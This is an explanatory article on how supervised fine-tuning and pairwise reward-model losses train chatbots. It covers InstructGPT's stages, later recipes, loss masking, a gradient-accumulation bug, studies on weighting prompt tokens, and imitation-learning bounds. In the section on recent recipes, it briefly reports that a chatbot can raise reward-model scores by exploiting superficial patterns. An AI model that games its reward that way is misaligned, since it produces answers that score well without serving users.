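# The supervised fine-tuning loss and the pairwise reward-model loss in chatbot training

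## What are the two losses, and what is each for?

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss and the pairwise reward-model loss are formulas that developers minimise when they turn a general-purpose language model into a chatbot. The SFT loss trains the model to imitate example answers that people provide. The pairwise loss trains a separate network, the reward model, to score any answer, using people's choices between two answers to the same question. A later stage of training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used both losses to train InstructGPT in 2022, and it trained the first ChatGPT with the same methods but slightly different data collection.

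Chatbot training starts with a pretrained or "base" model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text across a large sample of the web. Such a model may continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France. A base model may respond with similar questions about Germany and then Italy. After fine-tuning on examples of questions with answers, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

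### Tokens, probabilities and losses

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, and after the question about France the logits were 3 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "What". The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Here the sum is e³ + e¹ + e⁰ ≈ 23.8, so "Paris" gets a probability of 20.1/23.8 ≈ 0.84, "Lyon" 0.11 and "What" 0.04.

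The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is very small for a long response. Practitioners therefore add the tokens' log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of their probabilities) instead. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 have a joint probability of 0.1, and their log-probabilities, −0.69 and −1.61, add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative log-probabilities.

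A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on an example, so lower is better. If the right token is "Paris", a natural loss is minus its log-probability, here 0.17. If the right token were "What", the loss would be 3.17. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each of the model's parameters, that measure how the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. For example, if the logit of "Paris" were a parameter, raising it from 3 to 3.1 would lower the loss from 0.170 to 0.155, a slope of about −0.15. Training computes the slopes for all the parameters, often billions of them, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next examples.

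Cross-entropy generalises this loss to a target that is a probability distribution. For a target $p$ and a prediction $q$, it is $-\sum_i p(i)\log q(i)$, the average of $-\log q(i)$ over outcomes drawn from $p$. If the target is split evenly between "Paris" and "Lyon", the prediction above has a cross-entropy of $(0.17 + 2.17)/2 = 1.17$. If the target puts all its probability on "Paris", the cross-entropy is 0.17.

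KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p(i)\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$. It is zero when the two agree, and it is not symmetric. For a fair coin $p$ and a coin $q$ that lands heads nine times in ten, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.51 while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.37. Chatbot training mostly uses it to measure and limit how far the model drifts from an earlier version of itself.

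### The two formulas

Let $x$ be the prompt, meaning the conversation so far, and $y$ the response, the text the chatbot is to produce next, made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the chatbot seen as a probability distribution over responses, with $\theta$ standing for all its parameters. A demonstration is a prompt together with a response to imitate, and the SFT loss on one demonstration is

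$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the response tokens before the $t$-th. The loss adds up, over the demonstrated response, how improbable the model found each token that the demonstrator actually used. Lambert notes that pretraining uses the same loss function. What changes is the data, and also which tokens count: a loss mask, a 0/1 mark on each token, usually excludes the prompt, so that the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions.

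The pairwise loss needs a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, of which a person chose one ($y_c$) and rejected the other ($y_r$). The reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, with its own parameters $\phi$, maps a prompt and a response to a single number. Write $\Delta$ for the score difference. Then

$$L_{\mathrm{pair}}(\phi)=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

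The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952, $\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response. If the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one −0.3, then $\Delta$ is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70.

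The formulas are closer relatives than they look. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, describes the pairwise loss as binary cross-entropy, the loss of a classifier that has to tell which response won. The SFT loss is cross-entropy too, but over the whole vocabulary, once per token. In use they differ a good deal:

| | SFT loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A prompt and one response to imitate | A prompt and two responses, one preferred |
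| Model it trains | The chatbot, $\pi_\theta$ | The reward model, $r_\phi$ |
| What that model outputs | Text, token by token | One number |
| What the loss compares | Predicted tokens with demonstrated tokens | The score of one whole response with that of another |

Minimising the pairwise loss trains a reward model that scores responses. The chatbot itself doesn't change until a further stage of training uses those scores. Because a preference pair marks one response as better than another, it also records what kind of response to avoid, as Lambert points out. A demonstration lacks this information, since it only gives the model one specific text to reproduce.

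### One question through InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the three-stage procedure that became the standard account of how to build a chatbot. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020, and hired about 40 contractors to label data. Most of the prompts were requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's online interface, and the contractors wrote others. A request from Lambert's lecture, "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence", can show what each stage does if we imagine it was one of these prompts.

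In the demonstration stage, a contractor writes a good one-sentence explanation. The developers add the request and the explanation to a dataset of about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, then fine-tune GPT-3 on it with the SFT loss. The SFT model this produces answers requests instead of continuing them.

For the ranking stage, the developers sample several responses to the same request, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. In Lambert's example, one response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while another attributes the sky's colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The contractor prefers the first. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time because one ranking yields many pairs, six from four responses and 36 from nine. Their ranking dataset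 covered about 33,000 prompts, so without ties it would have held at least about 200,000 pairs.

To build the reward model trained on these pairs, Ouyang and colleagues started with the SFT model. They replaced its final "unembedding" layer, which converts the network's internal state into a logit for each token, with an output trained to give a single number. Their largest chatbot had 175 billion parameters, but they used reward models with 6 billion throughout, partly to save computation and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable.

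Reinforcement learning comes last. The chatbot begins this stage as a copy of the SFT model. It receives the request about the sky and writes a response, which the reward model scores. A KL penalty for departing from the SFT model is subtracted from the score, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. This stage used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and no human labels. During this stage, the chatbot learns what the contractors knew about good explanations only through the score.

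The model trained with the SFT loss is the starting point for both reinforcement learning and the reward model, and it is the reference for the KL penalty. It also generated most of the responses that contractors ranked. A poor set of demonstrations would therefore harm the later stages too.

The procedure became famous because it worked well. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the gain was not limited to the preferences of the people who had supplied the labels.

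### What published recipes keep

Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex recent models have not released full details of their training, so the following account relies on technical reports from other developers. Lambert writes that modern models trained with human feedback still always go through supervised fine-tuning first, and the datasets have grown enormously. InstructGPT used 13,000 demonstrations, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million, most of them written by language models.

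The reward model is less firmly established. Developers now tend to do without a learned score where a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from the chip maker Nvidia, describes SFT followed by a single unified stage of this kind. That stage covers maths and code, and also chat and safety, where the check is presumably less exact.

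Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also removes the reward model. It keeps the $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ form but computes $\Delta$ from the chatbot's own log-probabilities, so preference pairs train the chatbot directly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model family from the Allen Institute for AI, places DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The pairs no longer rely much on human judgement either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs that the developers built with a heuristic, another 125,000 for which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing responses from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

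For tasks such as creative writing, which no program can check, some developers use a language model as the judge. This generative reward model can reason about a response before grading it, whereas a conventional reward model outputs only a number. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines three sources of reward in its general-purpose stage: fixed rules, generative reward models, and "outcome reward models" that score finished responses. According to the paper, the outcome models give steady signals and train efficiently, but a chatbot can more easily raise their scores by exploiting superficial patterns. The generative models resist this better but are noisier. The name "outcome reward model" alone doesn't identify the loss used to train these models, because Lambert uses the term for models that learn from whether an answer was correct, not from pairs.

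*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest, dropping the scalar reward model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek still begins with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and still uses rules and test cases wherever they suffice. For everything else, the chatbot itself grades responses against rubrics (written lists of criteria), and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answering. DeepSeek claims that its method needs only a minimal set of human annotations and gives highly robust scores. The company trains more than ten specialist models this way, then merges them into one by minimising a weighted sum of KL divergences between the final model and each specialist, measured on text that the final model generates.

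The older arrangement is still in use. *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe published in September 2026, includes a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which a Bradley–Terry reward model supplies the score, alongside separate stages for reasoning and coding. It uses an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, instead of collecting new preferences. This stage takes its prompts from a public preference dataset and adds a penalty for length. *Rufus-Air* also tracks the score on a separate set of prompts during training, but cautions that these scores are noisy and that a higher one "does not always correspond to a better response".

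## How is the supervised fine-tuning loss computed?

The recipes above differ mostly in their later stages, and most start by minimising the SFT loss. Its formula is short, but developers have to decide which tokens count towards the loss and how to average over them. A mistake in either decision can damage a chatbot without triggering an error message.

### From probability to loss

The loss follows from the probability of the whole response, which by the chain rule of probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

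$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Developers want parameters that make the demonstrated responses as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of a response's probability, $-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, and training minimises it. In *To Mask or Not to Mask*, Vaughn (2024) derives the same formula from cross-entropy, with a target that puts all its probability on the token in the data.

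Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the demonstration has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and an end-of-turn token that marks the response as finished. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11. The total is about 1.02, or −ln 0.36, where 0.36 is the product of the three probabilities. About two thirds of the loss comes from "Paris", which has the lowest probability.

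The 0.8 is the probability of a full stop after "Paris", regardless of what the model would have generated first. During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, not from its own output. Because all the tokens are known in advance, the network can compute its predictions for every position in one pass.

### What one update does

At a single position, let $z_i$ be the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ its probability after softmax, and $k$ the demonstrated token. The loss and its slope with respect to each logit are

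$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}=-z_k+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\mathbb{1}[i=k].$$

The term $-z_k$ contributes −1 to the gradient for the demonstrated token and nothing for the others. The logarithm of the sum contributes $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$, for each token $i$. So the gradient for each token is its predicted probability minus a target, which is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other token.

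The three-token vocabulary from the previous section, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, shows the effect. The table is based on subtracting the whole gradient from the logits once, as if they were parameters. This step is far larger than real training would take.

| Token | Probability before | Gradient if "Paris" is demonstrated | Probability after | Gradient if "What" is demonstrated | Probability after |
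|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.844 | −0.156 | 0.874 | 0.844 | 0.632 |
| "Lyon" | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.177 |
| "What" | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.036 | −0.958 | 0.191 |

The update raises the demonstrated token's logit and lowers all the others, each in proportion to its probability. The gradients add up to zero, so the upward push on the demonstrated token equals the combined downward push on the rest. The push is small when the model already expected the token and approaches 1 when the token was a surprise. (Some methods change this by giving each token a weight that depends on the model's own probability for it.)

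A token's probability can rise even when its logit falls. When "What" is the demonstrated token, the logit of "Lyon" falls, but its probability rises from 0.114 to 0.177 because the logit of "Paris" falls much more.

The logits all depend on the same parameters, so training cannot adjust one logit at a time. Instead, the training code passes these slopes back through the network and changes the parameters. An update that makes "Paris" more likely here will also shift predictions at other positions and for other prompts.

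### Turning a conversation into labels

Training data usually stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system for background instructions, user for the person's messages, and assistant for the chatbot's. In one of Lambert's examples, the system message tells the model to answer like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. A chat template joins the messages into one text, with special tokens marking who wrote each message and where it ends. When a chatbot is in use, the application adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes until it produces the end-of-turn token. Model families use different markers, and Lambert warns that even a small mismatch between the template and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) can break training.

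The code then builds two rows of equal length, the inputs and the labels. The labels begin as a copy of the inputs, and the code overwrites those that shouldn't count with −100. In the software library PyTorch, as Raschka explains in a guide to prompt masking, the cross-entropy function by default leaves these positions out of both the summed loss and the token count used for averaging. For the question about France, the rows look like this:

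| Input | Label | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| System message and question | −100 at every position | No |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | −100 | No |
| "Paris" | "Paris" | Yes |
| Full stop | Full stop | Yes |
| End-of-turn token | End-of-turn token | Yes |
| Padding | −100 | No |

At each position, the network predicts the next token, so the code must compare the logits computed at the assistant marker with the label "Paris", one place to the right. Vaughn shows that the Llama code in Hugging Face's Transformers library does this by dropping the last position's logits and the first label before computing the loss. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for a fine-tuning tool, describes the same one-token shift. A developer who doesn't know that the library already does this may shift the labels again by hand. The model then trains on the wrong targets, and "Paris" may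 drop out of the loss.

The model still takes the masked prompt as input when it predicts the answer, and the gradient from "Paris" flows back through the network's internal representation of the question. The model can therefore still learn how questions affect answers. Masking saves no computation in the forward pass, since the network still has to process the prompt.

Whether the prompt is masked by default depends on the software and the data format. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels* points out that the usual code for assembling batches masks only the padding. For conversational data, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an option, `assistant_only_loss`, that restricts the loss to the assistant's messages. A developer who assumes that the library does this by default may train the model mostly on users' questions.

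Raschka advises leaving the end-of-turn token in the loss, because it teaches the model when to stop. If the mask removes this token, no term in the loss raises its logit at the end of a finished answer. At every position that does count, the demonstrated token is a different one, so the gradient lowers the end-of-turn token's logit. The resulting model may answer the question correctly and then continue, adding sentences or even the user's next message, until it reaches a length limit.

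This can happen by accident because some developers also use the end-of-sequence token for padding. If the code masks padding by looking for that token's number in the vocabulary, it also masks the real end of each response, according to a write-up of a talk at an AI Engineer conference. Masking by position avoids the problem.

In a conversation with several assistant messages, the loss can count all of them or only the last. Lambert describes both choices as common. The second can still cover every assistant message if the developer splits the conversation into examples that each end at a different one. Summed over tokens, the loss is the same as when all the messages are counted at once, because each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it, but the model has to process the early turns repeatedly. Counting only the conversation's last message makes more sense if the earlier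 ones contain errors that the model shouldn't imitate. For chatbots that use tools, Raschka recommends counting the tokens in the tool call and masking the tool's output.

**Padding and packing.** A batch is a rectangular array, so shorter examples need filler tokens at the end, which waste computation. Packing reduces the waste by joining several examples into one long row. The loss mask must follow the same example boundaries as the text, and some implementations also block attention between examples so that an unrelated earlier conversation cannot affect the predictions for an answer. Packing can also change the best learning rate (the size of each update). Lambert reports that Olmo 3 used a learning rate of 5 to 8 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning, compared with 1 × 10⁻⁵ for OLMo 2, and attributes the increase partly to packing, which puts more useful tokens into each batch and makes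 the gradient less noisy.

To check for most of these errors quickly, Raschka suggests decoding one batch before a long run and printing the positions, input tokens and labels, with a mark on each token that counts toward the loss. The first response token and the end-of-turn token should both be marked. An example in which every label is −100 also needs attention, because the average loss over zero tokens is undefined.

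### Sums, averages and a widespread bug

The formula so far adds up the loss over one response, but a batch contains many. If response $i$ has $T_i$ counted tokens and a total loss of $S_i$, three common ways to combine the losses from $N$ responses are the sum $\sum_i S_i$, the average over all tokens $\sum_i S_i/\sum_i T_i$, and the average of each response's per-token loss $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i/T_i$.

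In a batch of two responses, one might have 10 tokens at a mean loss of 2.0 and the other 90 tokens at a mean loss of 1.0. The token losses sum to 110, so the average per token is 110/100 = 1.10, while the average per response is (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.50. Averaging per token gives every token a weight of 1/100, so the long response gets 90% of the total weight. Averaging per response gives each token a weight of 1/20 in the short response and 1/180 in the long one, so a token in the short response counts nine times as much.

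Over a whole dataset, the sum and the average per token differ only by a constant factor, so the same parameters minimise both, and both are maximum likelihood. The average per response is a different objective, which gives more weight to each token in a short response. A practical drawback of summing is that the gradient grows with the number of response tokens in the batch, so the size of the updates may vary between batches. Fireworks AI, which offers fine-tuning as a service, lets customers divide the loss by the number of tokens or sequences, and recommends tokens for supervised fine-tuning.

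This choice led to an error that affected many training libraries until October 2024. Large batches often don't fit in a processor's memory, so developers use gradient accumulation, which means splitting them into smaller "micro-batches", adding up the gradients, and updating the parameters only at the end. The technique assumes that four micro-batches of eight examples should have exactly the same effect as one batch of 32 (muellerzr, 2024, *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*).

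Unsloth, a developer of fine-tuning software, reported that the assumption failed. Its training curves changed with the number of micro-batches. When Unsloth stopped dividing by the number of tokens, the curves matched, so the fault had to lie in the division. The code was averaging the loss within each micro-batch and then averaging those averages:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{S_m}{T_m}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M}S_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}T_m},$$

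where $S_m$ and $T_m$ are now the total loss and the number of counted tokens in micro-batch $m$, and $M$ is the number of micro-batches. If the two responses above fell into separate micro-batches, the code would compute 1.50 and not 1.10. Each token of the short response would get five times its proper weight, and each token of the long one just over half. The two formulas agree whenever all micro-batches have the same number of counted tokens, which probably helped the error to go unnoticed.

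Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed that the error affected its widely used Trainer. The correction is to count the target tokens in all the micro-batches first, then divide the summed token losses by that count. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, Trainer now passes this count to any custom loss function that accepts it. If the function doesn't accept it, Trainer divides the loss by the number of micro-batches, which can reintroduce the error.

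Hugging Face's *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* later corrected the label count, which had been slightly too high. The code apparently counted labels before the one-token shift removed the first label in each row. The effect would be small, and it would disappear when the prompt is masked, since the first label is then −100 and isn't counted.

### Counting the prompt as well

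Masking the prompt is a convention, and several groups have tested whether it helps. The argument for masking is strongest when prompts are long. In Raschka's example of 1,000 prompt tokens followed by 50 response tokens, an unmasked loss gets about 95% of its terms from text the chatbot will never write. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic reported a gain from masking. The argument against masking is that a model trained on only a few short responses may memorise them, and training it on the prompt tokens as well could reduce this overfitting.

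In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared the usual loss with one that also counts the prompt, except for the template's fixed markers. They fine-tuned Meta's base model Llama-2-7B on seven datasets and tested it on 21 benchmarks. Eighteen were traditional tests, such as multiple-choice questions and arithmetic. In the other three, a language model graded open-ended answers. In AlpacaEval 1.0, for example, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The table gives results for four of the datasets.

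| Training data | Examples | Mean of 18 tests, response only | Mean of 18 tests, prompt counted | AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate, response only | AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate, prompt counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 46.58 | 48.95 | 13.42% | 15.11% |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 45.54 | 48.00 | 21.54% | 30.77% |
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 47.18 | 47.84 | 4.42% | 9.78% |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 48.79 | 49.60 | 33.06% | 32.94% |

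The largest relative gain was on Less MMLU Chat, where the score more than doubled from a very low starting point. On the 18 traditional tests, the base model had scored 49.32 before fine-tuning, so for most datasets counting the prompt recovered only part of what fine-tuning had lost. Shi and colleagues don't propose their loss as a general replacement. It helped most when prompts were much longer than responses. It also helped more as they trained on smaller samples of one large dataset.

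Their evidence on overfitting is more direct. After training on LIMA, the model trained on both prompts and responses had a higher loss on the training responses than the model trained on responses alone (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on responses from a different dataset (1.17 against 1.32). All these losses exclude prompt tokens, so they are comparable. Shi and colleagues also tried a more familiar remedy, a KL penalty for departing from the base model. It preserved scores on the traditional tests but prevented the model from learning to follow instructions, cutting the LIMA model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version of the benchmark, from 2.58% to 0.06%.

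Developers can give prompt tokens a weight in the loss between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which counts them fully. OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a setting for this weight, with a default of 0.01, until the company removed it in January 2024. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten weights from 0 to 1 on two 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three versions of the Alpaca instruction dataset, and evaluated the 60 training runs on 13 benchmarks. They found no significant effect of the weight in the two versions where responses were on average 3.3 and 7.8 times as long as the prompts. In the third, where responses were only 0.08 times as long as the prompts, performance rose and then fell as the weight increased, and the fitted curve peaked at a weight of 0.242.

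The best weight depended heavily on the benchmark. Weights between 0.01 and 0.1 worked best on several multiple-choice and short-answer tests, but the gain was under two percentage points. On the two benchmarks of long answers, a weight close to 1 worked best and the gain was about 20 points. The way Huerta-Enochian and Ko built the short-response dataset may explain much of this larger gain. They reversed examples with long answers, so that the model had to read an answer and guess the question. The prompt in these examples contains the original long answer, and including it in the loss trains the model to write such answers. A dataset with naturally short responses might offer no such benefit.

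Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that small non-zero weights improved results but made the training loss more erratic, which contradicts OpenAI's explanation that its setting helped stabilise training. They suggest two other mechanisms. Small weights kept the model's parameters closer to those of the pretrained model, and larger ones reduced memorisation of the training responses. They also compared prompt weighting with four standard methods against overfitting, including dropout and weight decay. Prompt weighting did best when they rescaled the scores so that each benchmark counted equally, but the methods' plain averages were nearly the same, at 0.537 to 0.541 for Llama 2. They ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

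The largest test so far varied the weight on the response too. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, minimised

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\Big[\lambda_p\sum_{\text{prompt}}\log p+\lambda_r\sum_{\text{response}}\log p\Big],$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token and $n$ is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. They tried 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for both $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_r$, leaving out the case in which both are zero. With 35 settings, five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, this took 525 training runs. The conventional loss, with $\lambda_p=0$ and $\lambda_r=1$, never had the best average over five benchmarks. The best setting for each model and dataset beat it by 6.55% on average.

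That figure probably overstates the benefit. Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmark scores they reported, so some gain was almost guaranteed even if the settings differed only by luck. The gain was below 5% in nine of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and above 10% in the other six. It is also unsurprising that the conventional loss never came first, because if all 35 settings were equally good, each would win, on average, fewer than one of the 15 comparisons.

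The paper's results on individual benchmarks support masking more than its conclusion does. Across 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, the best prompt weight was zero in 32. Only five of the 35 settings have a prompt weight of zero, so chance would give about 11. When the prompt weight is zero, lowering the response weight only multiplies the conventional loss by a constant. In simple gradient descent this is the same as lowering the learning rate, and with the Adam family of optimisers, which most developers use, it should make almost no difference. Some of the apparent gain from a new loss may therefore come from a different learning rate, or be noise.

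Chatterjee and colleagues also ran a somewhat fairer comparison. They trained all 525 models further with DPO, which learns from preference pairs without a reward model. The settings that had looked best before DPO were still 2.44% better than the conventional loss after it, compared with 8.01% for settings picked after DPO. This suggests that a modest part of the benefit is real and survives later training.

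Findings differ on when prompt tokens help. Shi and colleagues, and Huerta-Enochian and Ko, found that they helped when responses were short relative to prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best prompt weight tended to be higher when responses were relatively long. But their correlation of 0.5 comes from only three datasets, and it is the weakest positive rank correlation possible with three untied points. The first finding rests on more datasets, and the risk of memorising short responses is a reason to expect it.

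For ordinary chatbot data, with plenty of examples and long answers, these experiments give little reason to abandon masking. A small prompt weight seems worth trying when data is scarce or answers are very short, as in the reading-comprehension dataset Vaughn used, where each answer is a single letter. Comparing training losses won't show which version is better, because each loss averages over a different set of tokens. Raschka recommends comparing the models' responses to instructions that weren't in the training data.

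## What does a model learn by minimising the supervised fine-tuning loss?

Loss masks and averaging determine which demonstrated tokens count towards the loss. What the model learns from those tokens depends on what the demonstrators wrote, and two people rarely write the same answer to a prompt.

### Copying the demonstrators

Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a demonstrator who sees prompt $x$ writes response $y$. With many demonstrations of one prompt, the average SFT loss approaches the cross-entropy between $p$ and the policy, which splits into two parts:

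$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)}_{\text{entropy of }p}+\underbrace{\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}.$$

The entropy measures how much the demonstrators' responses vary, and training can't change it. Training can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's, so maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations is the same as minimising this divergence.

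Suppose demonstrators write answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. If the model writes A with probability $a$ and B otherwise, its expected loss is $-0.6\ln a-0.4\ln(1-a)$. The loss is lowest at $a=0.6$, where its slope, $-0.6/a+0.4/(1-a)$, is zero.

| Probability of A under the model | Expected loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.311 |
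| 0.99 | 1.848 | 1.175 |
| 1.00 | infinite | infinite |

The lowest possible loss here is 0.673, which a model reaches by giving each answer as often as it appears in the training data. This is true even if A is always the better answer. A model that writes A 99% of the time would then be the better chatbot, but its loss would be nearly three times as high.

An application can sharpen the distribution after training, for example by always picking the most probable token. If A and B differ in their first token, the chatbot will then always write A. But it would always write B if 60% of the demonstrators had preferred B, so this method favours the majority answer, whether or not it is better.

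Real datasets usually contain one demonstration per prompt, so the model has to learn the 60:40 split from similar prompts. A large network could also bring the training loss close to zero by memorising each response. The KL result describes the target that training would reach with unlimited data, and only experiments can show how a model behaves on new prompts.

### What the loss leaves out

At each position, the loss depends only on the probability of the demonstrated token. Suppose the demonstration begins with "Paris", and two models both give that token a probability of 0.6. The first puts the remaining 0.4 on "Lyon", which is wrong, and the second puts it on "The", which could begin the correct answer "The capital is Paris". Both have a loss of 0.51, and an update lowers the logit of "The" in the second model as much as that of "Lyon" in the first. Similarly, a wrong digit in a medicine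 dose may add no more to the loss than an unusual adjective.

The formula also has no term for how good a response is. A developer who knows that A is better than B can delete the demonstrations of B or repeat those of A. Either change alters the proportions of A and B that the model learns to reproduce, but neither records that B is acceptable and A is better, which is the information in a preference pair.

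An ordinary demonstration doesn't show a chatbot how to recover from its own mistakes. In training, the model always continues from the demonstrator's tokens, a practice called teacher forcing, but in use it continues from its own. If it writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it has to continue from an error that a careful demonstrator wouldn't have made, and the training data may contain no example of a correction.

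### Do errors compound?

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple account of how such mistakes could add up. Suppose the model errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step until its first error, then gets every later step wrong. In a task of $H$ steps, the first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and results in $H-t+1$ wrong steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a response of 100 tokens has 4.9 wrong tokens on average, and one of 200 tokens has 18.8, almost four times as many. If the model recovered immediately after each error, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

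Ross and Bagnell proved a general version in 2010 for behaviour cloning, the name for supervised imitation in robotics and control. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates their result as an upper bound of about $R\cdot H\cdot L$ on the imitator's shortfall in reward. Here $R$ is the range of the total reward, $H$ is the number of steps, and $L$ is the average rate at which the imitator disagrees with the expert in situations that the expert reaches. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows with $H^2$. Ross and Bagnell also found a problem with only three states in which the shortfall is this large.

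Chatbots differ from that worst case. Many departures from the demonstrator's wording, such as starting with "The", do no harm. People also often judge a response as a whole, in which case $R$ doesn't grow with length. Foster and colleagues showed that the remaining factor of $H$ can disappear too when training uses the logarithmic loss, as SFT does. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

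$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\pi^\star$ the expert, $\hat\pi$ the imitator, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that training could choose from. The length $H$ doesn't appear. The proof uses the fact that the expert and the imitator follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is choosing the steps, so demonstrations of the expert's path are enough to control it. The factor of $H$ returns if each step has its own separately learned parameters, because $\log|\Pi|$ then grows with $H$. A transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, uses the same parameters at every position.

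The theorem assumes that the model could in principle match the expert exactly, which is doubtful when demonstrators draw on facts that the model lacks. Human writers also vary, and when the expert varies, the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The bound still doesn't depend on length if each response gets one overall grade, but if every step can earn reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $H^2$.

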